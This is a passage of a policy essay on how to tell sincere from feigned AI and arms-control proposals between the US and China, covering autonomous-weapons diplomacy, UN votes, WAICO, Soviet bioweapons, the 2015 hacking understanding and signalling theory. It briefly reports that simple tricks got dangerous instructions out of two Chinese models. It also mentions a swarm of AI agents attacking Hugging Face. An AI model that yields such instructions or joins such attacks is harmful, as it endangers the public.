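The same reasoning applies to Amodei's essay. A slower American industry might help China, but there is no sign that Beijing planted the idea of slowing down. Amodei based his case on incidents at American companies, China's government attacked him for it, and people had been proposing a pause since 2023. Chinese readers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss his evidence because his proposals on chips and distillation would benefit American companies, including his own. That benefit is a reason to be sceptical of his case for export controls, but it has no bearing on whether a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face.

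In Utah, O'Leary eventually agreed to shrink his project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the state senate raised concerns about it, and reaching that outcome did not require establishing who was paying the protesters.

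## Proposals made to be refused, and the blame for failure

A government can also win support abroad by offering an agreement that it expects its rival to refuse. Other countries, and the rival's own citizens, may hear only that one side proposed a limit and the other turned it down. The proposer looks responsible without giving anything up. It is feigning seriousness if it doesn't want the agreement on the terms it offers.

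A proposal made to be refused is a gamble, because the rival might accept it. Let *r* be the proposer's gain in reputation from a refusal, *h* the harm it would suffer from the agreement, and *p* the chance that the rival accepts. The proposal is worth making if (1 − *p*)*r* > *ph*, or equivalently *p* < *r*/(*r* + *h*). For example, if looking responsible is worth an invented 10 points and the agreement would do 40 points of harm, the proposer should make the offer only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is below 10/50, or 20 per cent.

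If the rival accepts, the proposer can still back out and suffer some embarrassment, *w*. It will do so if *w* is smaller than *h*, so it risks only the smaller of the two. When *w* is 15, the offer is worth making up to a 40 per cent chance of acceptance. When *w* is 50, the proposer is better off going through with an agreement it never wanted. An insincere offer can therefore bind the proposer, especially if it was widely advertised, because publicity makes both refusing and backing out more embarrassing.

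A rival may also come to accept a standing offer because it gets a new leader or loses interest in the weapon it was supposed to give up. If the chance of acceptance is 5 per cent a year, the chance over ten years is about 40 per cent. A government that suspects a bluff can take advantage of the proposer's risk of being accepted by agreeing in principle and asking for a draft text, but this only works if the text would restrict the proposer too.

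### Signs that a proposer wants a refusal

A government is unlikely to accept a demand that targets its main strength, so such a demand suits a rival that wants a refusal. But a sincere rival may make the same demand, because it worries most about what the other side does best. For example, a Chinese proposal for equal limits on compute would target the main American advantage, and an American proposal to stop companies from publishing their most capable models for anyone to download would target a Chinese one. Either proposal might be a reasonable safety measure.

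An offer with no means of checking compliance is safer for a proposer that plans to cheat, and it gives the rival a respectable reason to refuse. However, negotiators often settle the principle first and work out inspections later, so a lack of checks is stronger evidence of bad faith in a finished draft than in an opening speech. Similarly, publishing an offer before discussing it privately is suspicious between two governments that talk regularly, but normal at the United Nations, where states make most proposals in public.

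Definitions that exempt the proposer's own weapons are harder to excuse, since they make the agreement easier to accept for one side only. A government that has exempted everything it wants to build also doesn't need its rival to refuse, because it can sign the agreement and carry on as before.

### China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons choose and attack targets using sensors and software, without a person selecting each target. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

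On 13 April 2018, China's delegation in Geneva said it wanted to negotiate a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted China among 26 states that supported a ban (Wareham, 2018, *Report on Activities*). The campaign asked the delegation to clarify and learned that China wanted to ban use but not development or production. France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States rejected any negotiation of new law.

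China had submitted a position paper a few days earlier that described these weapons by five traits. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) argues that a ban on weapons with those traits could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising many other weapons. Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* goes through the traits one by one. The table draws on both.

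| Trait in China's definition | Weapons that would fall outside it |
|---|---|
| It carries a sufficient lethal payload | Systems built mainly to destroy vehicles or munitions |
| No human intervenes at any point in the task | Systems with even limited human involvement |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | The Phalanx, an automatic defensive gun that a human overseer can override |
| It kills regardless of conditions and targets | The Super aEgis II, an automated gun that can tell uniforms apart |
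| It learns in ways that exceed human expectations | Systems whose software does not change while they operate |

The fourth trait adds little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Few commanders would want a weapon with the third trait. Wyatt thinks it highly unlikely that a state would deploy a weapon it could not switch off.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes a prohibition on unacceptable systems, which it defines as those with "all of the five characteristics". A weapon with only some of these traits would therefore fall outside the ban. Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous if they remain under human control, comply with humanitarian law and allow people to suspend them at any time. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate them.

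A drone that nobody can recall but that reliably attacks only tanks would fall into neither category. The prohibition would not cover it because its effects are not indiscriminate, and it would fail the test for an acceptable system because nobody can suspend it. A serious negotiator would have to say how such a weapon would be treated. The Chinese paper does not, although it invites more specific criteria for autonomy and learning.

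On the day of China's 2018 announcement, its air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. Kania takes this as a sign that the diplomacy was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons. She also raises the possibility that Beijing wanted to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue, but she has no direct evidence of this motive.

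The narrow definition has more innocent explanations. Britain's defence ministry had used an unrealistic definition in 2011 that required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent". Wyatt notes that states and scholars often define these weapons in ways that limit what a rule would cover. China's armed forces also prize central control, and Kania doubts that they would want to use a fully autonomous weapon on a battlefield. China may sincerely have wanted to ban weapons that it considered dangerous and had no plans to use.

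The United States took almost the reverse position. A 2012 Pentagon directive defined a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition covers many more weapons than the Chinese one, but the United States did not offer to ban them. It submitted a paper, listed by the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, on the technology's "humanitarian benefits". Because the United States refused openly, it gained no credit for restraint and misled nobody about its aim.

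China's proposal therefore doesn't quite fit the pattern of an offer made to be refused. Beijing had little to fear from acceptance, since the treaty would not have affected most of its plans, and it might have kept the treaty faithfully. But the proposal was still misleading, because people who heard that China supported a ban on killer robots would have assumed that the ban covered the weapons armies were developing.

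### Voting when someone else will object

China's later votes are better evidence of how much it wants binding rules. The table shows five votes at the United Nations. Its sources are the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for the first vote, the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) for the second, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for the two in December 2025, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) for the last.

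| Resolution | In favour | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about autonomous weapons (November 2023) | 164 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | Abstained |
| Urgent work on rules for autonomous weapons (November 2025) | 156 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Further exchanges on military AI (December 2025) | 167 | Against | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
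| Human control of nuclear command systems (December 2025) | 118 | Against | Against | Did not oppose |
| Negotiations on autonomous weapons (October 2026) | 163 | Against | Against | Did not oppose |

Russia opposed all five resolutions. The United States did not oppose the first, under President Biden, but voted against the other four under President Trump. A government could vote against the nuclear resolution and still agree with Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the American vote looks especially inconsistent with that statement. The resolution covered whole systems of command, control and communications and referred to the goal of totally eliminating nuclear weapons, and a government could object to either. France and Britain also voted against it.

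China's record is more cautious than its speeches suggest. After calling for a ban in 2018, it abstained in 2023 on a text that mostly expressed concern and asked governments for their views. It still says it supports a binding agreement, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope. It is reasonable to want to define a weapon before banning it, but as long as states disagree on the definition, China can support a treaty without having to negotiate one. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that China's insistence on all five traits helps to keep states divided.

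The consensus rule makes this easier. If Russia and the United States are certain to object to a treaty, a third government that dislikes the treaty can stay quiet or even praise it. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether that government would have signed. China may be in this position, although Mako doesn't claim to know what China would do if the other two dropped their objections.

### Two more years in Geneva

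CCW members began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. At least 50 governments, including France, wanted a strict timetable, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. France had rejected new law in 2018, so even a state with advanced armed forces can change its position.

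Russia held up the opening session by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and no other government supported it. The United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines, but it said openly that it did not want binding rules. An official who expected the guidelines to lead nowhere would have been stalling, but the public record does not settle whether any official expected this.

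Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. A group of government experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

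Governments and campaigners were already arguing over who was to blame. Before the conference, a campaigner quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accused "some states" of weaponising the consensus rule. Afterwards, activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. China, whose definition would exempt most of the weapons in question, largely escaped the criticism.

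While the delegates were still meeting, Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions made by AI. American diplomats resisted binding rules in Geneva the same week that Treasury Secretary Bessent presented human control as an achievement of the summit. Similarly, the Chinese air force announced its drone contest the day China called for a ban. Neither coincidence proves bad faith. A government can think that soldiers should supervise AI and still not want a treaty that lets other countries judge whether its soldiers do.

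A group of smaller states could nevertheless make use of what both governments have said. They could combine the conditions in China's 2022 paper with Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding, and draft a short rule requiring every autonomous weapon to have a working means for a person to stop it. There are reasonable objections to such a rule, for instance that an enemy can jam the radio link carrying the order to stop. But if it were proposed, China and the United States would have to explain why they should not be held to their own statements. The expert group has until 2028, so there is time to try this.

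### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own forum. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement commits WAICO, which will be based in Shanghai, to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Guterres attended the signing, which gave it some of the UN's prestige. China had first proposed the organisation a year earlier, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026).

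The Arabic-language news site Arab48 reports in *بقيادة صينية* (2026) that twelve of the founding countries are Asian and ten are African. The others include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Countries that lack engineers have good reason to accept the places, whatever they think of China's motives.

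Members of WAICO took different positions in Geneva four months later, when Brazil helped propose negotiations on autonomous weapons while Russia held up the agenda. Membership is evidently a poor guide to whether a government wants binding limits on AI.

The organisation shows few signs of being an offer designed to be refused. Its published aims do not require the United States to give up chips or models, and China can pursue it without American consent. China gains if Washington stays out, because Beijing can then present itself as the government that cooperates, and also if Washington joins, because China proposed and hosts the body. The aims are also so general that the organisation's work could turn out to be mostly training, technical standards, promotion of Chinese products or serious safety research.

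China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, was sceptical before the organisation existed. Its researcher Alex Colville argued in 2025 that China's leaders see AI mainly as a way to raise the country's global standing. His strongest evidence was an official expert commentary, which said China's AI safety framework would help to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad. Colville also found that simple tricks could get dangerous instructions out of two leading Chinese models, while OpenAI closed his team's accounts after a single such attempt.

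A commercial motive is compatible with real safety work, since customers abroad may refuse products they consider dangerous. Colville's tests are more damaging to China's claim to lead in AI governance, because they show that at least two companies fell short of what the government asked of them. But the tests were informal, and the models are no longer recent. Chinese companies may have improved since then, and weak safeguards in 2025 would not prove that China's diplomats were insincere in 2026.

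### Each side's account of who blocks progress

Chinese officials present their country as the one that wants rules. In a paper for the CCW, China (2025) described its approach to military AI as "responsible and constructive". Its ambassador told a review conference in 2021 that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The Korea Times reports that Xi has since warned against "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. Listeners can tell that these remarks are about the United States even if it isn't named.

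American officials object to the kind of AI governance being proposed. In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In July, the administration directed agencies, in its AI Action Plan, to promote American AI worldwide and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China endorsed multilateral oversight. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, describes these positions as a reversal of the roles the two countries had played two years earlier.

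Washington, then, sees opposing a UN role as a way to stop China from gaining influence over American companies through an institution where it has many friends, not as a way to block safety. The objection may be sincere, but it is also convenient for a country whose companies lead in AI and would have the most to lose from international limits. Supporting the UN is convenient for China too, because it can endorse oversight knowing that the United States will refuse, and so avoid saying whether it would let UN inspectors into a Chinese laboratory.

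China has also blocked UN agreements, and its support for the UN evidently depends on what the UN proposes. In 2017, it reportedly rejected the final report of a UN group on information security, which contributed to the collapse of that process. Kania points out that Beijing was denouncing American "cyber hegemonism" while its armed forces were developing offensive cyber capabilities.

The United States could learn more about China's position by accepting part of it. For example, it might agree to let a UN body collect reports of serious AI accidents if both countries submitted them on the same terms. If China then raised new conditions, other governments would have evidence that its offer was not serious, which an American refusal could not give them. If China agreed, the United States would have to submit reports too, so the offer is worth making only if the United States is willing to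 do that.

WAICO could test China in a similar way. Its members could, for example, adopt a rule that developers must publish safety tests before releasing a powerful model. Half of the leading Chinese developers in Concordia AI's survey had published none in the past year. The other members would expect the host country's companies to comply first. The Chinese government would also find it harder to ignore a rule made in Shanghai than one made in Washington.

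## Agreements signed and not kept

A government that signs an agreement may still not follow it. It may violate the terms in secret, or keep to the wording while defeating the purpose, as Iran did when it suspended only the nuclear work it had already mastered. It may also gradually stop complying as its leaders and interests change. Or two governments may set up a mechanism, such as an emergency telephone line, that one of them does not use in an emergency.

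Some of these failures are better evidence of feigned seriousness than others, because feigning depends on what a government intends when it signs. A government that starts working against an agreement in the year it signs probably did not mean to keep it, whereas one that abandons an agreement after ten years may well have meant to keep it at first.

### The Soviet Union and the ban on biological weapons

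The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, forbids governments that join it to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it just as it was beginning a massive expansion of an offensive programme that dated from the 1920s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

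An organisation called Biopreparat directed much of the work. *Biohazard*, Alibek's memoir of helping to run it, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The health and agriculture ministries, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB took part. According to the Federation of American Scientists, between 1,000 and 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. Chas (2022) recounts that the Soviet military developed and mass-produced virulent strains of smallpox.

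Vladimir Pasechnik ran one of the laboratories. In 1974, the defence ministry offered him an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, supposedly to help Soviet microbiology compete with the West. Officially, the laboratory worked on vaccines and crop protection. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik understood its real purpose only after it was running. A foreign visitor who questioned him before then would have found him sincere but learned nothing about that purpose.

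Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. In May 1990, the two governments confronted Moscow. Biopreparat helped write the denial, and Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told Alibek he knew none of it was true. Alibek defected in 1992 and supplied many more details. In April 1992, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, ordered an end to offensive research. A 2012 history quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* concludes that his order "was, however, not obeyed".

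The convention could not have revealed any of this, because it had no inspectors and no formal system for checking compliance. It also allows work for peaceful and protective purposes, and a laboratory developing vaccines may need the same pathogens and much the same equipment as one developing weapons. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, another encyclopaedia article, only Russia has used this procedure, in 2022, to pursue a debunked conspiracy theory about Ukraine. The lack of complaints during the Soviet programme was therefore no evidence that governments were complying.

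Soviet officials may have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The treaty had no inspectors, so they had no good way to find out. This made the treaty as poor at reassuring suspicious governments as it was at catching dishonest ones. But suspicion would explain only why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons. Signing a promise to give them up while preparing to make more was still an unusually clear case of feigned seriousness.

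Inspections might not have exposed the whole programme, but they would have made its forty sites harder to explain. Seventeen years passed between the signing and Pasechnik's defection. An AI agreement that relied on defectors to reveal violations could be obsolete long before one came forward.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

In September 2015, President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The promise, as Kimmel quotes it, covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". It did not restrict ordinary spying on governments and armies.

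Nine months later, the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), which has the best available measurements of what had happened. It covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or worked in its interests, and identifies 262 cases in which they had broken into a network, 182 of them in the United States. Researchers documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 but fewer than five by May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that China seemed to be keeping its promise.

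But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye offers three other explanations. Xi was centralising the armed forces' hacking units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Researchers had also exposed Chinese operations, most famously in a 2013 report by FireEye itself that traced years of corporate theft to one military unit. The American government had begun to punish the hackers too. It indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, just before the decline began, and was reportedly preparing sanctions shortly before Xi's visit in 2015.

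MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some in the Obama administration saw the decline in attacks as proof that their approach worked. The timing of the indictments supports this view, but Xi's reforms were under way in the same months, and FireEye's data cannot separate their effects from those of the indictments. The promise itself may have had some effect. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit, though FireEye suspects that the hackers may have been trying to avoid embarrassment during the summit.

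The count also leaves out undetected intrusions. FireEye could see only part of the internet, mostly through its customers, and it describes a group that replaced its tools with stealthier ones after a report exposed them. Investigators often discover a break-in months later, so the latest months in such a count tend to look quieter than they were. These problems could exaggerate the decline, but they probably do not explain a fall of more than 90 per cent.

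The intrusions that continued were hard to classify. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, and another prepared to take a European consultancy's files on technology used in American military projects. Taking such files for the Chinese armed forces was ordinary espionage, which the promise allowed, but taking them for a Chinese manufacturer was a violation. FireEye points out that observers usually can't tell the purpose of a theft without seeing how the thief uses the data.

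The word "knowingly" also makes compliance hard to judge. The 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye doubted that the Chinese government directed them all to the same degree. In June 2016, an American official said the United States was not yet ready to declare China fully compliant, though talks on the details had gone well (NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*).

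Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and says neither government trusts the other to judge intent. The American accusations of 2026 about the distillation of AI models would be hard to settle under the agreement's terms. The agencies thought Beijing probably knew about the copying, but knowing about it is not the same as supporting it, and China denies that distillation is theft.

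This record is much weaker evidence of feigned seriousness than the Soviet one. China may have intended to keep the promise and later lost interest, or kept to a narrow reading of it throughout. It may also have promised to stop something it had already decided to reduce. An AI agreement would face the same problem if it banned research "intended" for military use, since both a bank and an army can use a model that finds flaws in software.

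### Unanswered calls and suspended talks

The American and Chinese defence ministries have a telephone link for emergencies. In 2023, a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and Washington said it was spying. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then tried to call his counterpart on the link. The Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel, who fears that the same could happen with a hotline for AI incidents.

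The hotline failed in a situation it was meant for, but the unanswered call does not prove that China set it up in bad faith. A government may want a hotline for one kind of crisis, such as a collision between warships, and then face another in which answering would be humiliating. It may also stay silent to show anger.

In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues and talks on climate change. It did so openly and deceived nobody, but climate change had nothing to do with the visit. If China thought that Americans valued the climate talks more than it did, suspending them was a way to punish the United States while losing little itself. The more one government visibly wants a dialogue, the more tempting it is for the other to suspend it over an unrelated dispute.

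An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in the months after the balloon incident argues that these arrangements were weak partly because China's defence ministry had signed them. Over two decades, the central government repeatedly ordered the ministry to break off military contacts, usually over Taiwan. The article proposes an agreement between the two governments instead. That might help, but a president can also suspend agreements he made himself. In November 2023, Xi promised President Biden that China would reopen the military channels, which suggests that Beijing valued them when relations improved.

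The United States suspends contacts too. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, the defence secretary delayed an annual naval meeting with the Soviet Union by six months. A 2014 law restricted military cooperation with Russia because of its actions in Ukraine. Any government deciding how much to rely on an AI incident channel should assume that either side might close it during a quarrel.

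### How two rival navies kept an agreement

The meeting that the Americans delayed in 1985 was held under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, one of the more successful agreements of the Cold War. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft routinely harassed each other. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes over an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The two governments signed the agreement four years later.

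The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement set modest rules. Ships had to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and avoid obstructing aircraft carriers during flight operations. They could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at another ship's bridge. Within two years, incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War, and no serious incident occurred between them. Relations were generally improving in the early 1970s, which may explain part of the decline but is unlikely to explain the lack of serious incidents during the war.

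Both navies wanted the agreement because it helped them avoid losing crews in accidents. Pedrozo adds that the Soviet Navy gained prestige from dealing with the Americans as an equal. Violations were also easy to notice, since a captain can tell when an aircraft flies low over his ship. If one navy went back to its old practices, the other could do the same the next day.

Naval officers managed the agreement themselves, which the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers one reason it succeeded. They met privately every year to review violations. At one of these meetings in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. An American diplomat who attended called this unheard of in arms control. The admiral would have found it much harder to admit the violation with reporters in the room.

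The meetings continued in 1980 despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan a few months earlier and new incidents at sea. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which they had sent to watch Soviet exercises. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review existed to deal with such violations, and that the Soviets might claim the agreement had lapsed if the review was postponed. The Americans went to Moscow on schedule and limited their protest to skipping the lavish outings.

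Both navies changed their behaviour because of the reviews. In 1983, John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that several kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them. The Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

Compliance was never perfect. In February 2017, a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter at more than 500 knots. Another U.S. Naval Institute article connects such passes to an old disagreement. Moscow had wanted the rules to specify minimum distances, but the Americans insisted on general standards of conduct. The general standards made the agreement possible but left room to argue about what counted as unsafe. The two navies still held their annual consultations in Moscow as late as May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

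The United States and China later copied many of these rules. They set up annual maritime consultations in 1998 and agreed in 2014 on rules of behaviour that discouraged simulated attacks, but dangerous encounters continued. China wants foreign forces to stay out of waters that the United States considers open to everyone, and the American admiral Samuel Paparo believed that Chinese crews had orders to be aggressive. If he was right, the aggression was deliberate, and better rules for preventing accidents could do little to stop it.

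Pedrozo, a former legal adviser to the US Pacific Command, opposed copying the Soviet agreement partly because China could have followed its wording while ignoring its purpose. In 2009, two Chinese cargo ships stopped in the path of an American surveillance ship after trying to snag a cable it was towing. An agreement between navies would not have covered the cargo ships, even though Chinese government vessels were directing them. An AI agreement that bound only state laboratories would leave a similar gap, since companies train most of the leading models.

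### When keeping a promise costs nothing

States appear to keep most of the agreements they sign. In the 1990s, a group of scholars concluded from this that enforcement matters little, and that most violations come from vague wording, limited capacity or changing circumstances. They recommended clearer rules, technical help and openness instead of punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose what to sign. If states mostly promise what they would have done anyway, they will have an excellent record of compliance, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how they would treat a demanding promise. Downs and his colleagues compare this to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes without asking how difficult the music was.

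An agreement is deeper the further it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements can bring larger benefits, but they also make cheating more profitable. Suppose an agreement is worth *b* a year to a government, cheating would bring a one-time extra gain of *t*, and the other side would respond by withdrawing for *n* years. Ignoring interest, the government does better to comply if *nb* > *t*. With invented numbers, if a shallow agreement has *b* = 2 and *t* = 3, the threat of a two-year withdrawal is enough to deter cheating. If a deep one has *b* = 10 and *t* = 75, the withdrawal must last eight years.

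If the other side has only a chance *q* of noticing, the condition becomes *qnb* > *t*. With a one-in-five chance, the deep agreement would need about 38 years of retaliation. The Soviet Union was in roughly this position in 1972, when it had much to hide and little reason to expect anyone to find it.

In the article's model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A 5 per cent cut holds if each is ready to retaliate for two periods, but even permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

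Several famous agreements were shallow by this measure. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and allowed the Soviet Union to finish those it had begun. The naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s was more ambitious, but its members broke it repeatedly, in ways that vague wording does not explain. Japan and Italy built cruisers about 20 per cent heavier than they announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000.

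The argument has a weakness, which Downs and colleagues partly concede. Measuring an agreement's depth requires guessing what states would have done without it. Downs and colleagues also have to account for some deep arms-control agreements without enforcement provisions, including the one that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. They suggest these look deep only because the Soviet system was collapsing. That explanation is less convincing for the missile treaty, which the two governments signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

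The same agreement can also be shallow for one member and deep for another. Most of the 140 signatories that Alibek mentions presumably had no biological weapons and wanted none, so they gave up nothing by joining the convention, while the Soviet Union would have had to give up a huge programme. If the Soviet Union and Iraq, the other notable violator, were the only ones to cheat, almost 99 per cent of the signatories complied, but the convention still failed to stop the largest programme of its kind.

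The Incidents at Sea Agreement required both navies to give up tactics they had used for years. But those tactics also endangered the crews of the navy using them, so the temptation to cheat was small. The agreement is good evidence that rivals can cooperate to prevent accidents that neither wants, but much weaker evidence that they would keep a promise to give up an advantage.

Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons required even less. MacCarthy and Schonander write that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's, and they see this as a possible model for future understandings on AI. Each side would say publicly what it already thought sensible, so neither would have to be insincere. Such declarations are easy to keep and can clarify what each government considers dangerous.

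It would be a mistake to count these declarations as a record of kept promises. Even if both governments made ten of them and honoured them all for five years, a negotiator would still not know whether either would obey a limit on training its best models. The same is true of a ban on weapons that nobody plans to build, and China's proposal on autonomous weapons came close to being such a ban.

However, a declaration can require more of its signatories over time. If one side's commanders came to believe that a person would take too long to respond to a nuclear attack, the 2024 statement would begin to constrain that side, and whether it complied would then be evidence of its seriousness.

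## Telling a serious counterpart from a feigning one

A government usually has to judge whether its counterpart is serious before either has signed anything, so it can't wait to see whether the other side keeps its promises. It can only look at what the other side says and does now, and ask whether a feigning government would do the same.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely. A minister who calls AI risk a common concern of humanity gives up nothing by saying so, and a feigning minister can use the same words. Cheap talk is still useful when nobody gains by lying. For example, two captains who want to avoid a collision can believe each other about which way they will turn. Cheap talk fails when one side would gain from having a lie believed, which is what both governments fear in AI talks.

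James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways a government can back up a statement. It can sink costs by spending money it will not get back whatever happens next, for instance to mobilise troops. Or it can tie its hands by making a later retreat politically damaging, for instance with a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking.

Fearon was writing about threats. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) applies similar reasoning to reassurance, where a government wants to prove that it is not waiting to exploit the other side. Kydd argues that it can do so by taking a step that leaves it somewhat exposed. The step has to be risky enough that a government bent on exploitation would not take it, but small enough that a trustworthy one can survive having misjudged its rival.

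Suppose, with invented numbers, that being believed is worth 30 points to a serious government, because it leads to an agreement the government wants, and 12 points to a feigning one, because it leads to a few months' delay. Both will take a step that means giving up 5 points, and neither will take one that means giving up 40. In both cases they act alike, so an observer can't tell which is serious. They act differently only if the step means giving up between 12 and 30 points.

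This works only because the serious government has more to gain from being believed. A feigning government that expects its rival to stop training models while it secretly carries on might value being believed at 60, and would then sacrifice more than the serious one on any gesture. The observer then needs a step that burdens a feigning government more than a serious one. Admitting an outside evaluator to a laboratory, for example, takes some of an honest developer's time and privacy, but it could expose a cheat's secret training and end the scheme.

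In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which honest and dishonest governments can send equally easily, from indices. An index is behaviour that observers think is too closely tied to a government's real abilities or intentions to be easily faked. Budgets and instructions to a government's own officials are examples. An index can lose its value once the government knows that others are watching it. If Washington announced that it was judging Beijing by the number of Chinese papers on AI safety, the number would soon rise, whether or not Beijing had become more serious about safety.

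### How much one step proves

An American or Chinese official might think there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is serious. The rival then agrees to attend talks, which the official thinks a serious government would do 95 per cent of the time and a feigning one 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 300 would be serious, of which 285 would attend, and 700 would be feigning, of which 630 would attend. Serious rivals would make up 285 of the 915 that attend, so the rival's agreement should raise the official's estimate only from 30 to about 31 per cent.

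The table repeats the calculation for a costly step. All the inputs are illustrative.

| What the rival does | Chance if serious | Chance if feigning | Belief that it is serious, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends talks | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Stays away | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Takes a costly step | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| Does not take it | 60% | 95% | 21% |

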